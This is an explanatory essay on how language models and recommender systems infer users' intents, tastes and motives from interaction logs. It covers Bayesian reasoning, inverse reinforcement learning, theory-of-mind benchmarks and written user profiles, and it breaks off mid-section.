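# Language models as interpreters of user intent from interaction histories

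## What is being inferred, and from what?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can describe in ordinary language what someone wanted, based on a record of what they did on a computer. Researchers and companies have used them this way since about 2023. The work continues older efforts in recommender systems (the software that chooses what a shop or streaming service shows each visitor) and human-computer interaction (the study of how people use machines). Both fields had long found intent hard to infer, because people do the same thing for different reasons and the computer stores only what they did.

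### The record and its gaps

An interaction history, or trace, is the stored record of what a user did with a system. *Intent-Satisfaction Modeling* (Bénédict, Odijk and de Rijke, 2023) uses logs from Videoland, a Dutch video service with a little over a million users. The data for each session are the seconds until the first trailer and the first full programme, the length of the visit, and counts of plays, searches, bookmarks and description pages opened. Other traces hold far more, such as a screenshot for every step, the text of the user's messages, or even the path of their eyes across a page.

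Hardly anything in such a log is a statement of preference. Behaviour that a system treats as a sign of preference is called implicit feedback, as opposed to explicit feedback such as a star rating. Suppose a shop's log shows that a customer bought a cookery book. She may love to cook, but she may also have bought it as a present, or regretted buying it. Hu, Koren and Volinsky write in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* that "we can only guess" people's preferences and true motives. Their examples include gifts, disappointing purchases and viewers who fall asleep in front of the television.

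Inaction is harder still to interpret. A viewer who skipped a show may dislike it, may never have heard of it, or may have been out that evening. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives a similar example from chat. A reader who copies a chatbot's answer presumably found it useful, but a satisfied reader may just as well not copy it. Finer measurements can also be ambiguous. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), 59 paid workers took part in 1,336 question-and-answer exchanges with a language model. Their behaviour varied widely and depended heavily on the length of the answer, so a long look may reflect the answer's length more than the reader's liking for it.

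Whole sessions can be as ambiguous as single clicks. Someone who watches a few trailers on Videoland and leaves may have found nothing, or may have been picking a film for the family to watch later. Bénédict and colleagues regard this missing context as the one weakness of behavioural data that more detailed tracking cannot remove. In *User Intents and Satisfaction with Slate Recommendations*, Lalmas and Mehrotra (2021) describe the same problem at the music service Spotify, where scrolling is a bad sign if the listener wants music at once and a good sign if she came to browse. They identified eight such purposes through interviews, a survey and clustering, then tried to predict from the logs how satisfied users had said they were. A single model for all sessions did little better than chance, even with the stated purpose among its inputs. A model that varied the weight of each signal with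 the purpose was over 20% more accurate. Analysts therefore need to know a user's purpose to interpret the signals, but without a survey they mostly have to infer the purpose from those same signals.

### Four levels of inference

If the trailers in the earlier example were all for animated films, a system could try to infer four things about the viewer. Her next action is what she will click when she comes back. Her task is what she was doing in this session, perhaps choosing a film for tonight. This is her intent, in the sense of what a person was trying to achieve with an action or a session. A stable taste would be a liking for animation that holds from month to month. Her motive is the longer-lasting reason she pursues such aims, for instance that she wants one evening a week with her children and no phones.

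Researchers often use "intent" for different things without distinguishing them. Jannach and Zanker (2024) reviewed 85 papers in *A Survey on Intent-aware Recommender Systems* and found that few define the term. In some papers it means a purpose, such as shopping for somebody else. In others it means interest in a product category, or little more than the user's last click.

Predictions of the next action are easy to check. A researcher hides the last entries of each trace, has the system predict them and counts the correct predictions. Of the 85 papers, 75 report experiments on stored data, and accuracy is by far the most common measure. But a correct prediction does not show that the explanation behind it is right. Many of these systems contain a few hidden variables that their designers describe as intents. Jannach and Zanker warn that these variables may capture only which items tend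 to go together, or that the better scores may come from having more adjustable parameters. Netflix's *IntentRec* (2024) predicts both the intent of a session and the next title, but it uses implicit signals as a proxy for the intent.

Checking a task inferred from a trace requires a statement of the task from another source. In *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories*, Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues (2024) took these statements from datasets meant for training software agents. For these datasets, someone had specified a task and then carried it out on a website or phone while a program recorded the screens and actions. Berkovitch and colleagues reversed the order, giving the model the recording and having it produce the task. Even then, a recording can fit more than one goal. Someone who books a table at a sushi restaurant may have wanted that restaurant, sushi, or any table in the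 area.

Few people write down what they want before watching television, and the datasets that most recommender research relies on contain no stated intents. Services can ask users about their intent, but few answer. Spotify showed its survey to three million users, and a little over 100,000 answered. At Videoland the response rate was 3%, and whether people reply depends on things like how much time they have and how satisfied they already are.

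A claim about taste can be partly checked against later choices and star ratings. Viewing frequency alone is a poor measure of taste because, as Hu and colleagues observe, a viewer may watch her favourite film only once but watch a series she merely likes every week. No entry in a click log can confirm a claim about motive, because two different motives could lead the same woman to watch the same films for years. Asking her yields her account of her reasons, which is evidence of them but not proof.

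### The inversion problem

Kleinberg et al. (2023) generalise this difficulty in *The Inversion Problem*. An inversion problem arises when the goal involves a mental state, such as a preference, but the data contain only behaviour, so someone has to infer the state from the behaviour it produced.

Their example is an imaginary "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and reorders accordingly. The owner has a weakness for Doritos and will finish any bag within reach. Because the owner also doesn't want to gain weight, they have always bought only a few small bags. The pantry reliably reorders milk and even finds new foods the owner likes. But it also replaces the small bags of Doritos with large ones, then orders more of those, and the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to.

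The pantry successfully predicts what its owner will eat. Another year of data would improve that prediction but wouldn't show what the owner wants, because the step from "eats" to "wants" is an assumption that no amount of eating data can test. Kleinberg et al. compare the situation to sonar. Converting an echo's return time into a distance requires physics, since the speed of sound in water depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. Interpreting behaviour likewise requires a theory of how mental states lead to actions. That requirement is easier to miss with behaviour because a click, unlike raw sonar data, seems to need no interpretation.

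The pantry example is fictional, so the argument depends more on an audit of Facebook that they report. In the United States, the feed-ranking algorithm placed posts by friends of another race lower, and in India it placed posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users, even after the auditors controlled for interest in the content. When asked directly, users said they valued both groups' posts about equally. People may give researchers a socially acceptable answer to a question about race. But the algorithm that suggests new friends, where users choose more slowly, showed no such pattern, and time pressure seemed to increase the bias in a laboratory version. These results fit the explanation that quick, automatic clicks are more biased than deliberate choices.

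A harder objection concerns what the inversion is supposed to recover. Kleinberg et al. use "preferences" to mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, and they concede that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. One could object that the self that eats crisps at midnight is no less real than the self that regrets it in the morning. I think their case survives this objection only in a modest form, but they mostly claim no more than that.

 

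Search engines already correct for one known bias in user behavior. People click the top results more often, even when better ones appear lower down. Eye-tracking studies measured this habit, and engineers corrected for it without having to infer everything else about a searcher's mental state. A pantry that allowed for more than one explanation of an empty Doritos bag would already be an improvement, and Kleinberg et al. suggest reporting a "psychological uncertainty interval" in such cases, analogous to a statistical one. They also propose surveying a small sample of people and applying the answers widely. If a survey found that 50-year-olds deeply regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week and 18-year-old athletes mostly do not, the pantry should respond to the same empty bag with a different order for each group. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in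 algorithm design*, likewise want psychology to inform the design of algorithms. Both proposals add general knowledge about people to the record of a user's behavior.

### Hand-built models and lists of numbers

Microsoft's Lumière project, which began in 1993, put such knowledge in by hand. In *The Lumière Project* (a 1998 conference paper, cited by the date it was posted online), Horvitz, Breese and colleagues (2013) first tested how well human experts could infer users' goals. Users worked through set tasks in Excel while experts in another room, who did not know the tasks, watched their screens and typed advice. The experts could identify goals, but they were typically uncertain and sometimes understood only after some confusion. When the advice was wrong, users still took it seriously and began to experiment with the features it mentioned, which the experts then read as confirmation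 that they had guessed the goal correctly.

The team used these sessions to build a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each link has probabilities attached. For example, a pause after a burst of activity is more likely if the user would welcome help, but also if something has distracted her. Experts supplied the probabilities and decided how quickly old evidence should lose weight. A purpose-built language translated raw mouse and keyboard events into observations such as "menu surfing". The network then computed a probability for each of about 40 problems a user might be having with Excel, and a separate probability that she wanted help at that moment. If the probability that she wanted help passed a threshold she could set, a window with advice opened.

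The Office Assistant in Microsoft Office '97 was a simplified descendant of Lumière. It covered thousands of goals, but it kept no lasting profile of the user, considered only a few recent events, and did not calculate whether help was welcome. Even the full Lumière could find only problems that somebody had listed beforehand, but it did show its uncertainty, as a bar chart of competing explanations.

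Recommender systems, by contrast, did without named explanations. In the method of Hu and colleagues, *r* is how much of a show a user has watched: 0.7 for 70% of it, 2 for two full viewings. The preference *p* is 1 if *r* is above zero and 0 otherwise. The confidence *c* = 1 + α*r* expresses how far to trust that preference, and α = 40 worked well in their experiments. One full viewing therefore counts 41 times as heavily as a show the user never watched. The program gives every user a list of numbers *x* and every show a list *y*, each typically 20 to 200 numbers long. It adjusts these numbers to minimize the sum of *c*(*p* − *x*·*y*)² over all pairs of users and shows, with a penalty on large values, and then recommends the shows with the highest product *x*·*y*. One of the numbers may track a liking for westerns, but the method does not name them, so a user who saw her own list could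 not tell whether it described her accurately.

### What language models changed

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that infers statements about a user from screenshots, or from anything else its model can process. Unlike Lumière, whose paper also had Horvitz as first author, it needs no special language for events. It gives each statement a confidence between 0 and 1. While one of the paper's co-authors was writing it, the system inferred that he was working on the section about general user models (0.8) and that he was struggling with the technical evaluation (0.5). These statements did not come from a predefined list, whereas most earlier work on recognising goals, as Berkovitch and colleagues note, chose a label from a fixed set.

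The third change matters most for ambiguity. From a wedding invitation on the screen, the system can infer with confidence 1.0 that the user has been invited to a friend's wedding, and with confidence 0.4 that he needs to buy or rent a suit. The invitation does not mention a suit, so the second inference relies on world knowledge that the language model has acquired from text about how people generally behave and why. The Lumière team avoided modelling common-sense knowledge about the content of documents in detail, but a language model already includes such knowledge.

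Everyday software now makes such inferences. In June 2026 OpenAI began to roll out "Dreaming", a memory system for ChatGPT that synthesises what it retains about a user (Gangwar, 2026, *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*). According to Caswell (2026), in *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, the resulting profile includes things the user never typed. *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (Tech Times UK, 2026) describes a study of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries, most of which the system had started without being asked and many of which contained psychological or personal information. Hornstein, in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*, writes that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code also takes notes on its users' preferences.

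The suit is a fairly safe guess, because many wedding guests do need one. "Struggling with the evaluation" is less safe, because an author who keeps returning to a section may be stuck or may be enjoying it. A model's general knowledge of people could reduce this ambiguity by providing what Kleinberg et al. found missing from behavioural data, a way to tell likely explanations from far-fetched ones. It could also hide the ambiguity, if the model gives one fluent explanation where several fit the trace equally well and the reader can't tell that there were others.

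## Why does behaviour leave intent open, and what can world knowledge add?

The guess about the suit combined an observation, the wedding invitation, with general knowledge about weddings. Probability theory has a rule for combining observations with general knowledge, and we can use it to see how much each contributed to an answer.

### Bayes' rule and equivalent explanations

Bayes' rule starts from a list of possible explanations. Each has a prior, which is its probability before anyone looks at the evidence, and a likelihood, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the explanation is true. One multiplies the two for every explanation, then scales the results so that they add up to 1. The scaled numbers are the posteriors, the probabilities of the explanations after the evidence. For an explanation *H* and evidence *E*:

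P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*E*)

P(*H*) is the prior, P(*E* | *H*) is the likelihood, and P(*H* | *E*) is the posterior. P(*E*) is the sum of P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) over all the explanations on the list.

People easily mistake the probability of a behaviour given an intent (the likelihood) for the probability of the intent given the behaviour (the posterior). Someone who wants to learn to cook will quite probably watch cooking videos, but that doesn't mean that someone who watches them probably wants to learn.

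When one compares just two explanations, P(*E*) cancels out:

P(*H*₁ | *E*) / P(*H*₂ | *E*) = [P(*H*₁) / P(*H*₂)] × [P(*E* | *H*₁) / P(*E* | *H*₂)]

The behaviour affects this comparison only through the last fraction, the likelihood ratio. Two explanations that predict the same behaviour are observationally equivalent, so their likelihood ratio is 1. Observing that behaviour, even a hundred more times, doesn't change their relative probability.

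### An invented example

Suppose a video service's log shows that three cooking videos played to the end on a woman's account late one night. She may want to learn to cook, may have been winding down before bed, or may have left autoplay on and gone to do something else. In this invented example, the likelihood of the log is 0.6 if she wants to learn or was winding down, and 0.3 if it was autoplay.

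A language model that explains the log has to get its priors from general knowledge. Suppose its priors are 0.7 for learning, 0.2 for winding down and 0.1 for autoplay. Multiplying them by the likelihoods gives 0.42, 0.12 and 0.03, which sum to 0.57, so the posterior for learning is 0.42 / 0.57, or about 74%. But if the true shares among the service's late-night viewers are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the correct posterior is 0.18 / 0.57, or about 32%.

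The next day she puts the ingredients from one of the videos on a shopping list. The likelihood of her doing this is 0.3 if she wants to learn, 0.02 if she was winding down and 0.01 if the videos were autoplaying. The table gives the probabilities at each stage.

| Explanation | Model: before | Model: after videos | Model: after list | True shares: before | True shares: after videos | True shares: after list |
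|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to learn | 70% | 74% | 98% | 30% | 32% | 88% |
| Winding down | 20% | 21% | 2% | 60% | 63% | 12% |
| Autoplay | 10% | 5% | under 1% | 10% | 5% | under 1% |

The videos changed the model's probabilities very little. They made autoplay about half as probable, and the other two explanations each gained a few points. Learning rose from 70% before the model processed the log to 74% after.

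More nights of viewing would not help. If she did the same thing on ten nights, for the same reason each time, the probability of autoplay would fall almost to zero. The model would then give learning a probability of 78% when the correct figure is 33%, making it more confident and slightly less accurate than before.

A program with no knowledge of people and equal priors for all three explanations would have put learning at 40%, much closer to 32% than the model's answer was. General knowledge about people makes an estimate more definite without adding any evidence about this viewer, and it improves the estimate only if it fits the population she comes from. Priors that did fit would have helped, since they make winding down the best guess, at 63%.

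The model in this example is badly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence does not match how often its statements prove true. If it gave each of a thousand such viewers a 74% chance of wanting to learn, only about 320 would want to. A model with the right priors would give each viewer a 32% chance and be well calibrated, but it still could not identify which viewers were among the 320.

The shopping list is different because it is 15 times as probable when she wants to learn as when she is winding down. It raises the model's odds of learning over winding down from 3.5:1 to 52.5:1. With the true shares, the odds rise from 1:2 to 7.5:1. Both calculations now favour learning, so a service that only needs the best guess can use either. The model's odds are still seven times too high, as they were at the start. They imply a 2% chance that she does not want to learn, when the true chance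 is 12%. That difference would matter to a service that acted only when it was nearly certain.

Research on choices between gambles shows a similar trade-off between prior knowledge and data. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) describes a 2015 competition to predict which of two gambles people would take. With 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, models built by psychologists and economists mostly beat general-purpose machine learning. In a later competition with 210 pairs, fairly generic machine learning did better than the psychological theories. With more than 10,000 pairs, an unconstrained neural network beat every existing theory, although a mixture of classic theories did as well and learned much faster. Prior knowledge mattered less as the data grew, but these data could distinguish between the theories, whereas ten more nights of cooking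 videos would not distinguish between a user's possible intents.

### Many goals fit one behaviour

The example has only three explanations because someone limited the list to three. Researchers who study inverse reinforcement learning ask how many would fit without that limit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which scores each action in each situation. A program then learns a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation, that earns as much reward as possible in the long run. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with an observed policy and tries to infer the reward function behind it.

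Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), started from the most favourable case, an agent that always acts optimally. They worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal, and found many. A reward function qualifies if, in every situation, no other action would lead to a higher total reward than the one the agent takes. A reward of zero everywhere always qualifies, because all actions then lead to the same total.

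Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling all the scores doesn't change the agent's preferences. The ambiguity matters when reward functions that fit the same behaviour represent different goals. If cooking videos are both the most instructive and the most relaxing videos on the service, a viewer who always picks them could be choosing optimally either to learn or to relax.

To choose one reward function from the set, Ng and Russell suggested taking the one under which the observed policy beats other policies by the widest margin. A computer can find this function efficiently, but the rule is a heuristic, and nothing in the behaviour shows that the function it picks is the agent's real goal. Ramachandran and Amir instead used Bayes' rule to combine prior knowledge with the observed actions, which gives a probability distribution over reward functions. Some recent systems use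 language models to help compute such probabilities.

Seeing the same person in other circumstances can narrow the set of possible intents. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, confirm that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. They also consider agents that choose partly at random, taking worse actions less often. An observer who sees such an agent pursue the same reward in two sufficiently different environments can recover that reward, except for a constant that does not affect behaviour. The shopping list helped for a similar reason, since a would-be cook has something useful to do in a supermarket that someone who only wanted to relax does not.

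How well behaviour reveals intent also depends on whether people are trying to make themselves understood, and users of a video service rarely are. In an experiment that Ho and Griffiths describe, participants crossed a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. One group only had to reach the goal, while another also had to show an observer which tiles lost points. An inverse reinforcement learning program estimated the rewards better from the second group's behaviour.

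### Irrationality adds a second unknown

The results so far assume that people pursue their goals well, or that their mistakes are random. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the person's wishes into actions and includes all their biases and lapses. Even an observer who knew the person's policy π perfectly could not tell from the policy alone which pair is right, because every pair with *p*(*R*) = π fits equally well.

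For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy, because a planner can return the same policy whatever the reward. Without assumptions about how rational the person is, their behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any goal.

Scientists usually deal with results of this kind by preferring simpler explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and found that some absurd pairs are among the simplest. In one, the person wants nothing and happens to behave this way. In another, the person's only wish at each moment is to do what they are doing. Either description is barely longer than a description of the behaviour itself, and no pair that fits the behaviour can be much shorter.

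They also consider reversing both halves of a sensible explanation, so that the reward function becomes −*R* and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour stays the same, and the two minus signs barely lengthen the program. Simplicity therefore cannot be used to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

Suppose the viewer of the cooking videos is still watching at one in the morning before a working day. She may value the videos more than sleep and be acting sensibly. She may value sleep more but find it hard to stop watching. Or she may dislike the videos and always do the opposite of what she wants. With a suitable planner for each, all three explanations predict the same viewing, and we can't reject even the last one for being more complex.

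The argument has limits. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. The results hold for languages in which operations such as changing a sign take little code. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. Part of their case is that a reasonable explanation has to include the exact strength of every bias. It would have to account for why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They also point out that people disagree about what is reasonable, citing a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour.

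However, people judge one another's motives all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these "normative assumptions" and argue that nobody could learn them from behaviour alone.

### What a prior learned from text can supply

Text is a promising source of such assumptions because diaries, novels, product reviews and advice columns describe what people did, why they did it, and often whether they regretted it. The text used to train a language model includes many accounts of people who stayed up too late against their better judgement, but hardly any of people who watch videos they hate because they always do the opposite of what they want. The model can therefore give the absurd explanation a very low prior probability, which a preference for simplicity could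 not do.

This is a real gain, but it comes from how people usually explain each other's behaviour, including their disagreements. Nearly everyone would reject the idea that a viewer is doing the opposite of what she wants, and the model can safely reject it too. It is harder to choose between a viewer who loves the videos and one who can't stop watching. The model's prior will tend to favour whichever explanation is more common in text, which may not reflect how common each is among viewers. People who write about cooking videos are probably keener cooks than people who doze off watching them, and a model that treats the writers as typical could easily arrive at roughly the 0.7 in the example. The same process can produce stereotyped claims about users.

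No amount of viewing data would reveal that mistake, because both explanations predict the viewing equally well. A survey of the kind Kleinberg et al. propose might reveal it, but would not settle whether to judge what she wants by her choices at midnight or her regrets in the morning.

### An experiment with known answers

Theory shows that behaviour can be ambiguous, but not how ambiguous it is in a particular setting. Measuring that requires agents whose goals and values are known. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2025) created such agents by having a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, play characters in a text-based dungeon. The characters moved from room to room, found treasure and met people who needed help or offered bribes.

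Each character had one of 36 profiles, which combined one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) with one of nine belief systems. The belief systems came from *Dungeons & Dragons*, which classifies characters as good, neutral or evil and as lawful, neutral or chaotic. A motivation, as Starace and Soule use the term, is an in-game goal, so it resembles intent. A belief system explains why a character helps or robs a stranger, so it is closer to a motive.

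They then trained neural networks to predict the profile from the play. The filtered data contained 10,338 games and about 1.2 million steps. The networks identified the motivation correctly in 98–100% of cases. The best network identified the belief system correctly 34% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing.

Starace and Soule also express the results in bits, the unit of information. Four equally common motivations leave 2 bits of uncertainty, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to find the right one. If *Y* is the true label and *Ŷ* the prediction, the information recovered is

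I(*Y*; *Ŷ*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *Ŷ*),

that is, the uncertainty before the prediction minus the uncertainty that remains after it. For motivations, the predictions recovered 1.95 of the 2.00 bits, or 97%. For belief systems they recovered 0.52 of 3.17 bits, or 16%.

The errors are consistent with observational equivalence. A character may help a stranger out of duty, compassion, obedience to a rule or a wish to keep good and evil in balance, and the log records the same action in each case. Betrayal and theft have fewer possible explanations. The best network recognised 59% of the chaotic evil characters but only 23% of the lawful neutral ones. More data of a similar kind helped little. The designers raised the share of rooms with a test of values from 30% to 81% and gave the networks the questions that characters asked about their surroundings, but the accuracy of an older type of network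 rose by only 3.8 percentage points.

The 16% is not a reliable measure of how much human behaviour reveals about human values, because one small model played every character, and not always convincingly. In one published example, a chaotic evil character reports a warden's cruelty to higher authorities, and this scores 0.9 out of 1 for fit with the profile. Starace and Soule write that such behaviour is widespread in their data and probably comes from the model's safety training. If a character ignores its belief system, nobody can infer that belief system from its actions. Some of the missing information may therefore be due to poor acting, while a better classifier might have found some of the rest. The experiment cannot separate these possibilities.

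It also did not test language models as interpreters of behaviour. The networks that inferred the profiles had been trained on labelled games and had no broad knowledge of human motives. When Starace and Soule tested them on games that three other language models had played with the same profiles, accuracy fell to between 59% and 64% on motivations and to between 11% and 22% on belief systems. A separate check found that the other models played their roles about equally coherently, so they had probably expressed the same profiles differently. The networks had learned how one population behaves and were applying it to another. A language model risks a similar error when it applies its idea of a typical user to an unusual one.

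### Do language models know enough about people?

To infer motives from behaviour with Bayes' rule, a model has to know how common each motive is (the prior) and what people with that motive would be likely to do (the likelihood). Ho and Griffiths call a prediction of behaviour from beliefs and desires a forward model, and an inference from behaviour to beliefs and desires an inverse model. A forward model can be part of an inverse model. Ho and Griffiths also say that people can infer beliefs and desires from only a few observations because they have so much background knowledge.

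Mistakes in the likelihoods can do as much harm as mistakes in the prior. Suppose a model had the right shares for the late-night viewers but put the probability that someone winding down makes a shopping list at 0.2, when the true value is 0.02. It would then give the list too little weight and put learning at 43%, when the right answer is 88%.

*MOTIVEBENCH* (Yong, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tests knowledge of both kinds with 600 multiple-choice questions about 200 scenarios. Some questions describe a person, a situation and an action and ask for the motive, some give the motive and ask for the action, and others ask for both. The scenarios came from invented characters, Amazon reviews and blog posts. Language models drafted the questions, and the researchers corrected them by hand. Fifteen people then answered the questions, five per question, and agreed with the answer key 93% of the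 time.

GPT-4o scored highest of the 29 language models, with 81% overall, 92% on the Amazon questions and about 77% on the others. Larger models generally did better than small ones. Telling models to reason step by step lowered most scores, including GPT-4o's, which fell to 76%. Yong and colleagues found that models tended to be too rational and too idealistic, and to prefer the most logical motive where people chose the one that suited the situation. The GPT-4o version tested dates from May 2024, so these scores probably understate what models can do today.

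The high score on purchases is encouraging because purchases are a common kind of interaction history. But the questions also describe the buyer and the circumstances, which a shop's log usually does not. The answer counted as correct is the one people agree on, so a model that does well has learned how people normally explain behaviour, which a preference for simplicity does not provide. The test does not measure how often those explanations are true of actual buyers.

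*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests the step from mental state to behaviour more directly. "ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others. The dataset contains 1,147 two-sentence stories in which somebody lacks an important piece of information. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model must say whether Mary knows about the mould, then whether she will pay or report it, and then whether paying was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

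| Model | Knows what the person is aware of | Predicts the behaviour | Judges the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Models nearly always answer correctly that Mary doesn't know about the mould, but then often predict that she will report it. Scores far below 50% show that this mistake is systematic. In another story, a neighbour sees a woman carrying her toolbox, which has a venomous snake hidden inside. In its step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, relying on information from the story that the neighbour didn't have. Newer models aren't reliably better. GPT-5, released in 2025, predicted behaviour less accurately than o1-preview, released in 2024.

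A model that reads an interaction history could easily make the mistake of assuming that the user saw every available option. Suppose a customer buys an expensive frying pan, and the shop's records show that a cheaper version was in stock on a page she never opened. The model might conclude from these records that she prefers expensive brands, when she hadn't seen the cheaper pan.

Much of the gap closes when the prompt includes the model's own earlier answer. Gu and colleagues added the awareness question and the model's answer to the prompt before asking about behaviour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67% to 97%, and GPT-4o's from 50% to 83%. A general instruction to think step by step helped less. These models evidently had most of the knowledge they needed but did not use it without the reminder.

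Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found the same pattern in small open models. Llama 3.1-8B recognised what people knew in 99.4% of the stories but predicted their behaviour in only 28.9%. A reminder raised this to 63.2%, and brief extra training on a related question and its answer brought it to 69.7%. In the earlier tests by Gu and colleagues, the same model had scored 88.1% and 38.5% without help, so the figures depend considerably on the procedure. Saxena and colleagues found that some of the remaining errors were predictions that followed general world knowledge instead of what the person in the story could have known.

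Models from 2026 still struggle with a related skill, tracking what one person believes about another person's beliefs. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) reports results on 1,800 such questions, which don't involve predicting behaviour. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-6 Sol answered 59.4% correctly, Claude Opus 5.5 59.1%, Gemini 3 Flash 57.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 45.6%. The main runs did not use the models' extended thinking, which might have raised the scores. With the HopTrace method, all four models scored between 70% and 73%.

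## How is a written profile made from a log of clicks and plays?

To make a written profile, a recommender system gives a language model part of a user's log and prompts it to describe her tastes. The system then uses the description to choose what to show her next. Each step loses information, and the model fills some of the gaps with its knowledge of people, sometimes wrongly.

### The case for words over numbers

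Most recommender systems represent a user as a list of numbers, like the lists that Hu and colleagues computed from viewing logs. Radlinski, Balog and colleagues made an early case for using text instead in *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (2022). They proposed that a system write a short summary of a user's interests from her ratings, reviews or viewing times, and then recommend items from that summary alone. If the system also used a hidden list of numbers, correcting the text might not change the recommendations.

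A user can read such a summary, fix its mistakes and add things she would like to watch but never has. She could also take it to another service, which couldn't use the first service's numbers. The summary has to be short, though, because a longer one is harder for her to check, even if it can hold more about her.

Radlinski and colleagues give the example of an invented film viewer who liked *The Shawshank Redemption* and disliked *The Hangover* and *Saving Private Ryan*. The system's summary includes a liking for films about prison and a dislike of romantic comedies and films about the Second World War. The viewer then rewrites it to say that she dislikes films about drunken behaviour but enjoys more refined romantic comedies, and that she avoids violence unless the cinematography is great. Her ratings fit both versions. In a second example, the system's summary includes a liking for beer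 events, and the user adds that he brews his own beer, which a list of events he attended could not have shown.

Some engineers prefer numerical profiles to written ones. In *Prompt Tuning as User Inherent Profile Inference Machine*, Lu, Du and colleagues (2024) argue that generated profiles contain too much irrelevant text and take too long to produce. Their system puts adjustable vectors after phrases such as "This user's hobby is" and tunes them to maximize the probability that a language model assigns to the user's real behaviour. In Bayesian terms, this maximizes the likelihood without using a prior. The system then replaces each vector with the nearest of a few codes, which an ordinary recommender can look up quickly. Huawei's app store has used the method since May 2025 on a page with two million daily users.

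Nobody can check such codes by reading them, but readable text isn't necessarily more accurate. Lu and colleagues give the example of a language model that infers "career success" from purchases of luxury goods, though the buyer might equally be in debt.

### From the log to a summary

*Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (Tan, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called BLUE, whose input is a list of product names with the user's star ratings. BLUE prompts a language model to summarize, within 200 words, the preferences that would help predict the user's next purchase. The list has no dates and omits products the user saw but did not buy, so the model has no record of which alternatives the user turned down.

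*LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more thorough way to prepare logs, used by a video platform with billions of users. The platform discards videos that the user reported as a bad experience, groups the rest by similarity and passes a few titles from each group to the model. For training data, the team also removed sensitive videos and groups with few watches. These steps make the log easier to summarise, but they can remove an interest that the user has only just taken up.

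The team tested these choices on several hundred users who had clicked on named topics, so it could compare the summaries with those topics. Titles worked better than the videos' full descriptions, which often contain advertising and music credits, and better than automatically chosen keywords, which were too general. Grouping made the summaries more specific. The model produced only "bengali tv shows" from a plain sequence of one user's titles, but it named the individual series when the titles were grouped.

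The model has to use world knowledge to interpret a title or a name, and it can guess wrong. One user in Tan and colleagues' data had reviewed Roosevelt Field, a shopping mall that shares its address in the log with a Bloomingdale's department store. In a profile from partway through training, the model cited the mall as evidence of an interest in baseball. In a later profile of the same user, it listed a Subway in the small city of Rome, New York, presumably a sandwich shop, under easy access to transport.

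Summarising loses more information. In *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles*, Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues (2024) generated profiles from people's reviews and found that the profiles omitted preferences the reviews rarely mentioned. Because the average rating in their data was 4 out of 5, most profiles contained only likes. Tan and colleagues suspect that summarising also loses fine distinctions. Their profiles were least competitive for electronics, where a buyer may need a particular brand or a part that fits a particular device.

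### From the summary to a recommendation

A system can use the finished profile in two main ways. It can prompt a language model to score each item from the profile and the item's description, which is slow. Or it can use an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that texts with similar content get similar vectors. The system computes vectors for all its items in advance and recommends the items whose vectors are closest to the profile's.

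The faster method can reverse the meaning of a profile. In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) had a small language model write each user's profile from 50 films the user had rated. They then added a sentence saying that the user did or did not want a certain kind of film, such as one in which the dog dies. Each system ranked 100 films, half of them of that kind. The researchers measured the change in a score that is 1 if all the films of that kind come first, 0 if they all come last and about 0.5 if the order is random.

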